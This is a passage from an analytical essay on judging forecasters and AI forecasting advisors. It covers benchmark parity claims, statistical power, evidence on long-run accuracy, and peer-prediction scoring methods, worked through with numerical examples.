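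*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) notes that the original superforecaster sample and the latest AI models have no questions in common. A plain Brier score would therefore favor whoever had the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same question, as *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains from the benchmark's published code. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better). If a new AI system scored 0.070 on a later set where the market scored 0.080, its raw score would be better than the superforecasters', but its adjusted score of −0.010 would be worse.

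At the start of 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues equated this gap with about a year of AI progress and extrapolated the trend to predict parity in November 2026. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. It could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, and a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The p-value for Cassi's overall result was 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

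The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the rankings depend on which questions have resolved, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* expands on the point about the old baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their normal work. Some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also needed little judgment about novel events.

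Good Judgment also objects that the AI systems see market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench receive the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On the benchmark's 0-to-100 index, always answering 50% scores 50, and Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged scores about 70.9. In August 2026, three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's baseline models, which lack the tools that outside teams add, scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

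The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison with them remains fair in this respect. But because the forecasters had the prices, the score measures how much they add to a price that anyone can look up. An analyst who already knows the market price should therefore give little extra weight to an advisor that mostly repeats it. Otherwise she would count the market's evidence twice, as section two described. If no market exists for her question, she can't infer from a good score on market questions how well the advisor performs without a market price.

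The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The best current substitute comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where paid professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so near-parity holds only for the best systems, which may not include the one an analyst uses.

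Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems forecast short-run events about as well as the best human forecasters. The remaining dispute matters little for most users, because whether an analyst should follow an AI advisor depends on whether it forecasts better than she does, and few analysts forecast as well as a superforecaster.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

A single outcome is weak evidence of which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, the analyst says 65% and her advisor says 45%. The advisor is closer, and its expected Brier score is better by 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. But if the event happens, the analyst scores better by 0.18, and if it doesn't, the advisor scores better by 0.22. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.2, ten times the advisor's expected advantage.

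Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the standard error of the difference to 0.2 ÷ √n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For that, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

0.02 = 2.80 × 0.2 ÷ √n

n = (2.80 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 784

If ten of the analyst's disagreements with her advisor resolve every month, she will need six and a half years to collect enough of them. By then she will probably have replaced the advisor several times. The number required is sensitive to the size of the advantage and the amount of noise.

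| Difference in Brier score | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 126 | 502 |

The standard deviation depends mainly on how far apart the two forecasts are. For an event with true chance q it is 2 × gap × √(q(1 − q)), so forecasters who nearly agree are easier to compare. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065 across the 57 questions. At that level, about 83 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02. A study of reliance can't assume such a low standard deviation, because the cases that reveal reliance are those where the person and the advisor disagree substantially.

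The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about employment, house prices and tax revenue may all depend on whether there is a recession. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 2,200. Adding participants doesn't help, because their forecasts are scored against the same outcomes.

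A comparison with too few questions will often find no significant difference, which is easy to mistake for equality. To support a claim of parity, an evaluator should define in advance the range of differences too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the bots' average at 1.25 points below the professionals', with an interval for the difference from −4.87 to 2.37. If a three-point deficit matters, this result doesn't establish parity, because the interval includes larger deficits. It is still a clear improvement on the previous year's 20-point deficit.

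### From short-run records to long-run reliance

Forecasting benchmarks consist mostly of questions that resolve within weeks or months. A government that wants advice on pension costs in 2060 or the risk of a catastrophic pandemic this century has to decide whether an advisor's success on short-run questions is a reason to rely on the same advisor for long-run ones.

The best evidence on this comes from human forecasters. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, with some questions reaching to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates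 of the various long-run risks.

On this evidence, short-run accuracy doesn't help an evaluator choose between a forecaster who thinks catastrophe likely and one who thinks it remote. The more accurate short-run forecasters may also be more accurate about 2100, but nobody can check this yet because the outcomes are unknown. The finding itself is tentative. If all 169 participants entered the calculation, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores from 38 questions also measure skill imprecisely, which pulls any real correlation towards zero. The accuracy of the tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in measured skill to correlate with anything.

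Accuracy did not even carry over well from one short-run subject to another. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. An evaluator who had seen only the AI questions would have concluded that experts deserved more reliance than superforecasters on questions about technology generally.

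Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further set of AI forecasts covering about 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports his own misses, such as a forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by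 the end of 2026, when it had already reached 94% by September. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

The misses are large but far from independent, because progress on mathematics, programming and revenue all followed from the same underlying trend. Todd says many people, himself included, expected that trend to slow. If it had, the company leaders would have looked the worst and the superforecasters the best. The record is therefore good evidence that superforecasters' methods worked badly on AI in this period, but much weaker evidence that company leaders forecast well.

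AI forecasters seem to have the same blind spot as people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. An analyst who hears 5% from both a superforecaster and an AI may treat these as two independent opinions, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if both extrapolate from history in the same way. Alexander also says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

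For long-run advice, the evaluator should treat the advisor's advantage as uncertain and report results under more than one assumption. In the earlier case, the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the advisor's have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are independent, so the best weight for the advice is 0.8. If the advisor's errors also grow to 0.2 on twenty-year questions, the best weight falls to 0.5. An analyst who keeps using 0.8 then has an expected squared error of 0.027 rather than 0.020, and counts as over-relying. If the advisor's advantage persists and the analyst uses 0.5, her expected squared error is 0.0125 rather than 0.008, and she counts as under-relying. With only short-run outcomes, an evaluator can't tell whether 0.8 or 0.5 is the mistake, but can tell the analyst roughly how much each mistake would increase her expected squared error.

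### When people forecast with AI help

A benchmark describes only the AI advisor. To judge reliance, an evaluator also has to observe people using the advisor, but most studies of AI-assisted forecasting don't measure reliance.

In the largest trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant they could consult at any time. One group's assistant was instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another's was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past. A control group had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

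The improvement in accuracy doesn't show that people relied on the assistants well. Participants gave no forecast before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate how far they moved towards it or whether they moved more when it was good. The noisy assistant's success has at least two possible explanations. People may have used discernment, spotting its bad advice and ignoring it, or they may have copied it indiscriminately and still gained because it forecast better than they did.

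If the analyst in the earlier example of economic and political questions always followed the advisor, her average accuracy would be higher with advice than without it. A trial that compared these two averages would therefore look like a success, but it would not show the further 0.20 she could have gained by deciding case by case whether to follow the advice.

The trial also had only six outcomes, however many people took part. Whether the superforecasting assistant helped more than the noisy one depended on a single question. When Schoenegger and colleagues left that question out, the superforecasting assistant's gain rose to 41%, while the noisy assistant's was 29%.

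Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people used AI advice in a pilot with 77 participants. They worked in teams of three on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and each entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted those with AI access into three working styles. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 25.

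| Group | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI access scored about 13.6 on average, barely better than the 14.7 of those without it. Reporting only this average would suggest that the AI made almost no difference, but some people appear to have gained a great deal and others to have lost more. Those who used the AI to confirm what they already thought had the worst scores, worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

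These figures are suggestive at best. Ming classified the styles afterwards, in groups as small as nine people, and teammates discussed the same questions. The nine successful collaborators also scored much higher on tests of intellectual humility and curiosity, so their style may not have caused their accuracy. Anyone could have scored about 3.5 just by looking up the public market price. The people who adopted the AI's answers averaged 10.4, but exact copying should have produced a better average, since even the weakest model scored 7.1 on its own. They may have altered the answers, received different ones in conversation, or drawn harder questions.

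A third experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured reliance directly with the judge-advisor design. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert. Whether those weights were appropriate depends on the size of the advisor's and the participant's errors. If the errors are independent, 0.65 is the best weight for an AI whose typical error is about 73% of the participant's. The 95% interval for that weight, 0.42 to 0.79, includes the best weights for AIs with anywhere from half the participant's error to slightly more than the participant's.

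A trial with the judge-advisor design could measure both accuracy and reliance once its questions resolve. It would need a control group that forecasts twice without advice, because people also improve by thinking again. The evaluator could also randomly give each participant a strong advisor on some questions and a deliberately weakened one on others, then check, before the questions resolve, whether people moved further towards the strong advisor. She would first have to confirm on already resolved questions that the weakened advisor is worse, since the noisy assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial was quite useful.

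### Scoring before the outcome arrives

An evaluator can sometimes score an early forecast before the outcome is known, by comparing it with a later forecast made with better information. If the analyst and her advisor forecast in January whether a law will pass by December, the evaluator can score their forecasts against the prediction market price in September, which already reflects most of what has happened since January.

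The formula that shows the Brier score to be proper also shows why this works. If an event really has probability m given what people know in September, the expected Brier score of an earlier forecast p is (p − m)² + m(1 − m). The second term is the same for every forecaster, so ranking them by their squared distance from m gives the same expected order as waiting for the outcome, without the luck of the final result. In the earlier example, the analyst said 65% and the advisor said 45%. If the later price averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the advisor's expected advantage is still 0.02, but the standard deviation of the score difference falls from 0.2 to 0.04. This reduces the number of questions needed for 80% power from 784 to 32.

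That saving depends on the later forecast being unbiased. If the true chance is 50% but the market has drifted to 60%, the evaluator wrongly judges the analyst's 65% to be better than the advisor's 45%. The ranking reverses once the market passes 55%, halfway between the two forecasts, so an error of just over five points is enough. Unlike the luck of individual outcomes, a consistent bias doesn't average out over more questions.

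An evaluator can use questions that have already resolved to check how much better later forecasts are. Over 3,175 ForecastBench market questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the earlier price and 0.0767 for the price ten days later, a reduction in error of about 9%. This supports using later prices, but it also suggests that an evaluator who waits only ten days is comparing forecasts with a price nearly as uncertain as the earlier one.

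The later forecast must also be independent of the advice. If many traders consult the same AI, its January forecast may move the September price towards it and so appear correct. An advisor that copies market prices will also score well against later ones, because it shares any errors that persist in them. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and the system's written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Using the same advisor's September forecast as the benchmark would be even weaker, because an advisor that never changed its forecast would receive a perfect score.

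Interim scores might also give users some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues found important, though nobody seems to have tested whether people learn from them as they do from correct answers. An evaluator who shows users interim scores should say that the scores are provisional.

For questions that take decades to resolve, a later forecast may be no better informed than an early one. The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, but even then an estimate of existential risk by 2100 will rest largely on judgment. The evaluator can still ask forecasters to predict what another capable group will say (reciprocal scoring) or look for contradictions among an advisor's long-range forecasts. Neither method compares a forecast with what happened.

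## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

An evaluator cannot wait to see how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, so they can only score a forecast of that number by comparing it with other people's forecasts. Researchers call this peer prediction. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 versions and concludes that most reward honesty in theory, but that few experiments have shown they make people more truthful.

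### Paying people to agree

The simplest version rewards two people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built an online game in which two strangers saw the same image and earned points for typing the same label. Lehmann uses a picture of an Iberian lynx to show the weakness of such rewards. A player who recognises the species is more likely to earn points by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the full name.

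Forecasters have the same incentive to hold back what only they know. Suppose two of them start at 50%, and each then finds a private piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to "yes" puts the chance of "yes" at 80%. Her partner's evidence will agree with hers only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so she expects the partner's forecast to average 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. If her pay falls with the squared distance between the two forecasts, she maximizes her expected pay by reporting 61%.

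If her partner reasons the same way and reports 61% or 39% instead of 80% or 20%, her best report falls to 54%. Each further round of reasoning removes 64% of the remaining distance from 50%, until both report 50%. In 2014, Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved more generally that payments for agreement bring out only what everyone already knows in common.

### Scoring an answer as a prediction of other answers

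Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better payment rule in 2005. The evaluator treats each person's answer as a forecast of what someone else will answer and grades that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a journal editor has two reviewers. One in five submissions is good, and each reviewer likes 60% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a paper that one reviewer likes has a 60% chance of being good, so the chance that the other reviewer likes it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. If the first reviewer dislikes the paper, that chance is 15%. Paying reviewers to agree would encourage a reviewer who likes the paper to lie, because her colleague will probably dislike it. Under peer prediction, the editor instead uses her report to forecast whether her colleague will like the paper, recording 40% if she says "like" and 15% if she says "dislike".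 Her expected Brier score is then 0.24 if she is honest and 0.30, which is worse, if she lies.

The editor has to know all these rates, which is rarely realistic, and the reviewers can collude. If both reject every paper, each scores 0.02 every time, far better than the 0.15 they would average by being honest. In 2014, in the first experiment on the method, Gao and colleagues had online workers play many rounds of a simple version. Lehmann reports that the workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while a control group on a flat fee was more truthful. But the game favoured the flat fee because honesty took no effort, and a flat fee would give nobody a reason to research a difficult forecast.

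Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works without the evaluator knowing the rates. She asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of the share of others who will give each answer. The first part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The second part is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share, so it rewards answers that prove more common than people expected. Suppose 65% of respondents say yes and everyone predicted 75%. On the second part, saying yes scores ln(0.65 ÷ 0.75) = −0.14, and saying no scores ln(0.35 ÷ 0.25) = 0.34.

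Respondents can expect honest answers to score highest because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks a policy is harmful will give a higher estimate of how many people share that opinion than someone who thinks it is harmless. She therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her opinion is, and expects to score highest by reporting it. The argument assumes many respondents, a fixed list of answers and shared starting beliefs.

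Most experiments on the truth serum have tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann finds that this assurance generally works by itself. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77% without the assurance and 47% with it.

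The truth serum can give forecasts odd scores. In a survey of experts on energy prices, it gave high scores to forecasts that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% and by 51% or more, but a negative score to a forecast of 26–50%. This is odd because the middle forecast can't be further from the truth than both of the others, whatever happens to prices.

### The surprisingly popular answer

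In 2017 Prelec and colleagues used the same two questions to choose an answer for the group. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer gets more support than people predicted. If 65% say yes but people predicted 75%, the rule picks no, even though most people said yes.

The rule makes sense for a question such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. People who believe it is have no reason to expect disagreement, and might predict that 82% will say yes. People who know that the capital is Canberra also know how common the mistake is, and might predict 62%. If 65% of people say yes, the average prediction is 0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62% = 75%. Support for "no" is therefore higher than predicted (35% against 25%), so the rule correctly picks "no". It works here because the better-informed people also know more about what others believe. On a question that nobody understands,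 surprising support for an answer may only mean that people misjudged how others would answer.

In the original tests, the rule was right more often than the majority, but Lehmann cites later studies that found little or no advantage over simpler methods. The result also depends on the exact formula. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, describe a successor that uses probabilities. It doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of others' forecasts. If the 65% and 75% were average probabilities instead of shares of votes, this formula would give 2 × 65% − 75% = 55%, which still favours yes.

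### Correcting for an unreliable stand-in

A person's answer can have the expected relationship to other answers and still be wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) addresses this with a score that, under certain conditions, has the same average as a score against the real outcome. The evaluator uses another person's yes-or-no answer as a stand-in for the outcome and corrects for how often such answers are wrong.

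Let S(yes) and S(no) be the scores a forecast would receive if the true answer were yes or no. Let m be the chance that the stand-in says no when the truth is yes, and f the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. The surrogate score is

if the stand-in says yes: [(1 − f) × S(yes) − m × S(no)] ÷ (1 − m − f)

if the stand-in says no: [(1 − m) × S(no) − f × S(yes)] ÷ (1 − m − f)

Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no, and someone forecasts a 70% chance of yes. Her true Brier score would be 0.09 if the truth is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Her surrogate score is −0.043 if the stand-in is yes and 0.623 if it is no. If the truth is yes, the surrogate score averages 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which matches her true score. However, the surrogate score is noisier. The gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.40 to 0.67, and it would grow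 to 2.0 if the stand-in were wrong 40% of the time.

Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from how often people agree. The evaluator collects three answers to each of many questions and counts how often one person says yes, two people both do, and all three do. If the truth is yes for 60% of the questions and each person independently errs on 20%, these figures are 56%, 40% and 31%. People answering at random with the same overall share of yes would produce 56%, 31% and 18%. Only one set of error rates fits the three figures, provided the evaluator knows whether the truth is yes for more than half of the questions. She needs to know this because people who always said the opposite of what they believed would agree just as often.

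Wang and colleagues tested surrogate scoring and four other peer scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. They used each score to select roughly the top tenth of forecasters without looking at the outcomes, then averaged those people's forecasts. When their figures are halved to match the Brier scale used so far, the average of everyone's forecasts scores 0.145 across the 14 sets, and the average of the selected people's forecasts scores between 0.111 and 0.115.

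In one set, selecting forecasters made the forecasts less accurate. The average of all forecasters scored 0.237, but the selected forecasters scored between 0.261 and 0.268, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The majority was right on only 62% of the questions in that set. But in another set the majority was right on just 58%, and four of the five peer scores still helped, so an evaluator can't predict whether selection will fail from the majority's accuracy alone.

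### Predicting a panel of experts

People have less reason to hold back private evidence when the person they are predicting is better informed. In the first example, a forecaster who believed 80% expected a partner with one piece of evidence to report 61% on average. She would expect an average of 74% from a partner with five independent pieces and 78% from one with ten. If the partner knew the answer for certain, she would expect an average of exactly 80%, her own belief, so a sufficiently well-informed partner can take the place of the outcome.

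Reciprocal scoring gives this role to a panel of people with good forecasting records. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the panel into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and more accurate predictions earn larger prizes.

Forecasters who are scored against each other may agree on an easy answer instead of a careful one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by deviating alone. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and everyone who does it arrives at the same figure. Then the three can win only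 if they all answer 500 million. The assumption that modellers will agree is a strong one, since two careful modellers could easily reach different figures for the next hundred years.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general argument. A forecaster puts in effort e and obtains an unbiased estimate of the true figure θ, with an error variance of 1/e. She then reports a forecast f. If others' forecasts average f̄, her total loss is

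α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e)

where α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the strength of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best report is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her expectation of the others' average. If the others honestly report unbiased estimates, she expects their average to equal the truth. Both parts then point to her own estimate, so she reports it.

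The prize also increases effort. In a large group, individual errors cancel out and f̄ equals θ, so her expected loss is (α + π)/e + C(e). If C(e) = ce, her best choice is e = √((α + π)/c). A prize with π = 3α therefore doubles her effort.

The argument for honesty assumes that forecasters have no shared opinion about θ beforehand. If they do share one, as in the example where both began at 50%, they again have a reason to move their reports towards that opinion. A well-informed panel reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

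Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail. First, a forecaster may think the other group is biased and report what she expects it to say. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to assume bias in people with strong records. Second, she may ignore a fact that she thinks the other group has missed. To make such misses less likely, they recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, a person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Third, forecasters may be lazy, which organisers can discourage by having everyone contribute visibly to team discussions and by judging written explanations. Fourth, friends in different groups may coordinate their answers, which anonymity and additional groups would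 make harder.

### Testing reciprocal scoring on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts by using questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The analysis covered 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group was unscored, and a lottery would decide who won the prizes.

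The table shows median errors, standardised so that zero is the unscored group's average and lower is better. The secondary measure covers all five percentiles that participants gave for each quantity, not just their central forecast.

| Group | People | Error (central forecast) | Error (secondary measure) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
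| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring was statistically indistinguishable from Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat no scoring. On the secondary measure, reciprocal scoring was worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). The study therefore shows that reciprocal scoring beats having no incentive, but not that it matches scoring against outcomes. Even the central forecasts don't rule out a real difference. When means were compared instead of medians, reciprocal scoring was worse than Brier scoring by 0.06, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.19. The top of that interval is about as large as Brier scoring's whole advantage over no scoring, which was 0.18.

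The conditions were also favourable. All ten questions resolved within a month, so participants could base their forecasts on recent data. Lehmann points out that they were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they may have expected to be much closer to the truth than themselves, whereas the method normally requires people to predict a group like their own. The superforecasters were competing for a prize for accuracy against the real outcomes. Nobody could offer that prize for questions without an outcome, such as those about pandemic policies in Karger and colleagues' second study.

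### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own, which becomes the new price. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then replaces the outcome in scoring, because the person who made it could draw on all the earlier ones.

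If a forecaster moves the price from p to q and the final forecast is r, her payment is

r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

This is how much she improved the log score, averaged as if r were the true probability. (Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy payment.) Suppose the price is 0.5 when she arrives and the final forecast is 0.8.

| Her report | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.142 |
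| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 |

A forecaster near the end could profit by misleading whoever makes the final forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, she believes 49%, but other evidence could have led her to 99%, and her successor has almost no evidence. If she starts from a price of 0.5, reporting 49% earns her about 0, while claiming 99% earns her about 0.64 because her successor believes her and repeats it. If enough people with independent evidence forecast between her and the final forecaster, their evidence would outweigh the lie.

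The market therefore pays the last few forecasters a flat fee, and it closes at random so that no forecaster knows whether she is one of them. If organisers want about 40 forecasters and plan to pay the last 10 a flat fee, they would close the market with probability 1/40 after each forecast. Each forecaster then has a 22% chance of being among the last 10.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational and neutral towards risk, and know this about one another. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that people can infer what earlier forecasters knew. Each forecaster's evidence must also meet some minimum of usefulness without being close to conclusive.

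The two most important assumptions are a common prior and independent signals. A common prior means everyone would give the same probability before seeing any private evidence. Signals are independent if, once the truth is known, one person's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a dispute about long-run risks, where people start from different views and read many of the same sources.

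Collusion is less attractive than in the journal example. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone scored after the first person earns nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people. Lehmann describes two experiments with similar markets, which paid traders according to the market's own final price. In a 2020 experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, people traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and this kind of market was as accurate as one that paid according to the true share. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have noticed how the two markets differed. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, markets that paid according to their own final price were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

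### Errors that everyone shares

Peer prediction rewards information that others already share or will come to share, so it doesn't penalize an error that everyone makes. Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 80% because all the forecasters trust the same outdated study. One of them discovers the flaw and concludes that 50% is right. If she moves the market's forecast to 50% but later forecasters return it to 80%, her score falls by 0.193. If they accept her correction and the market closes at 50%, it rises by 0.223. She breaks even at a final forecast of about 66%. The market at least gives her a chance to convince others, whereas in reciprocal scoring the other group never sees her argument.

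Forecasters are more likely to share errors when they all consult the same AI model. In the earlier example with independent errors (standard deviations of 0.2 for the analyst and 0.1 for the AI), the best weight for the AI's estimate was 0.8. Suppose 50 such analysts, whose own errors are independent, all give the same AI this weight. Each analyst's expected squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.008. But every forecast now includes the AI's error, so the errors in any two analysts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8.

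Without the AI, the average of the 50 forecasts would have an expected squared error of 0.0008, because most of the individual errors would cancel out. With the AI, it is 0.0064. The advice cuts each analyst's expected squared error to a fifth, but makes the error of the group average, which an evaluator would use in place of the truth, eight times as large. The contrast would be smaller for real analysts, who share some errors even without AI.

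Paying analysts by their distance from the group average also encourages over-reliance. In a large group where the others give the AI a weight of W, an analyst who gives it a weight of w has an expected squared distance from the average of

(1 − w)² × 0.04 + (w − W)² × 0.01

This is smallest when w = 0.8 + 0.2W. If the others use the correct weight of 0.8, her best weight is 0.96. If they then move to 0.96 as well, hers becomes 0.992, and the process stops only when everyone copies the AI. If analysts care as much about being right as about the prize (α = π in Karger and colleagues' model), they settle on a lower weight of 0.89, which is still above the correct 0.8.

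Surrogate scoring can't detect the problem either, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose everyone repeats the answers of an AI that is right on 80% of the questions in the earlier example. Each person then says yes on 56% of the questions, and any two people, or all three, also say yes together on 56%. Only error rates of zero fit this pattern, so the evaluator would conclude that everyone is always right and would score people against the AI's answers as if those were the truth.

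Using several AI models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A better precaution is to score people who use the AI against a panel that does not use it. In the example, the best weight then returns to 0.8, because the panel's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In practice the errors may still overlap, since the AI may have learned from the same books and articles as the panel.

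### What peer scores reveal about reliance

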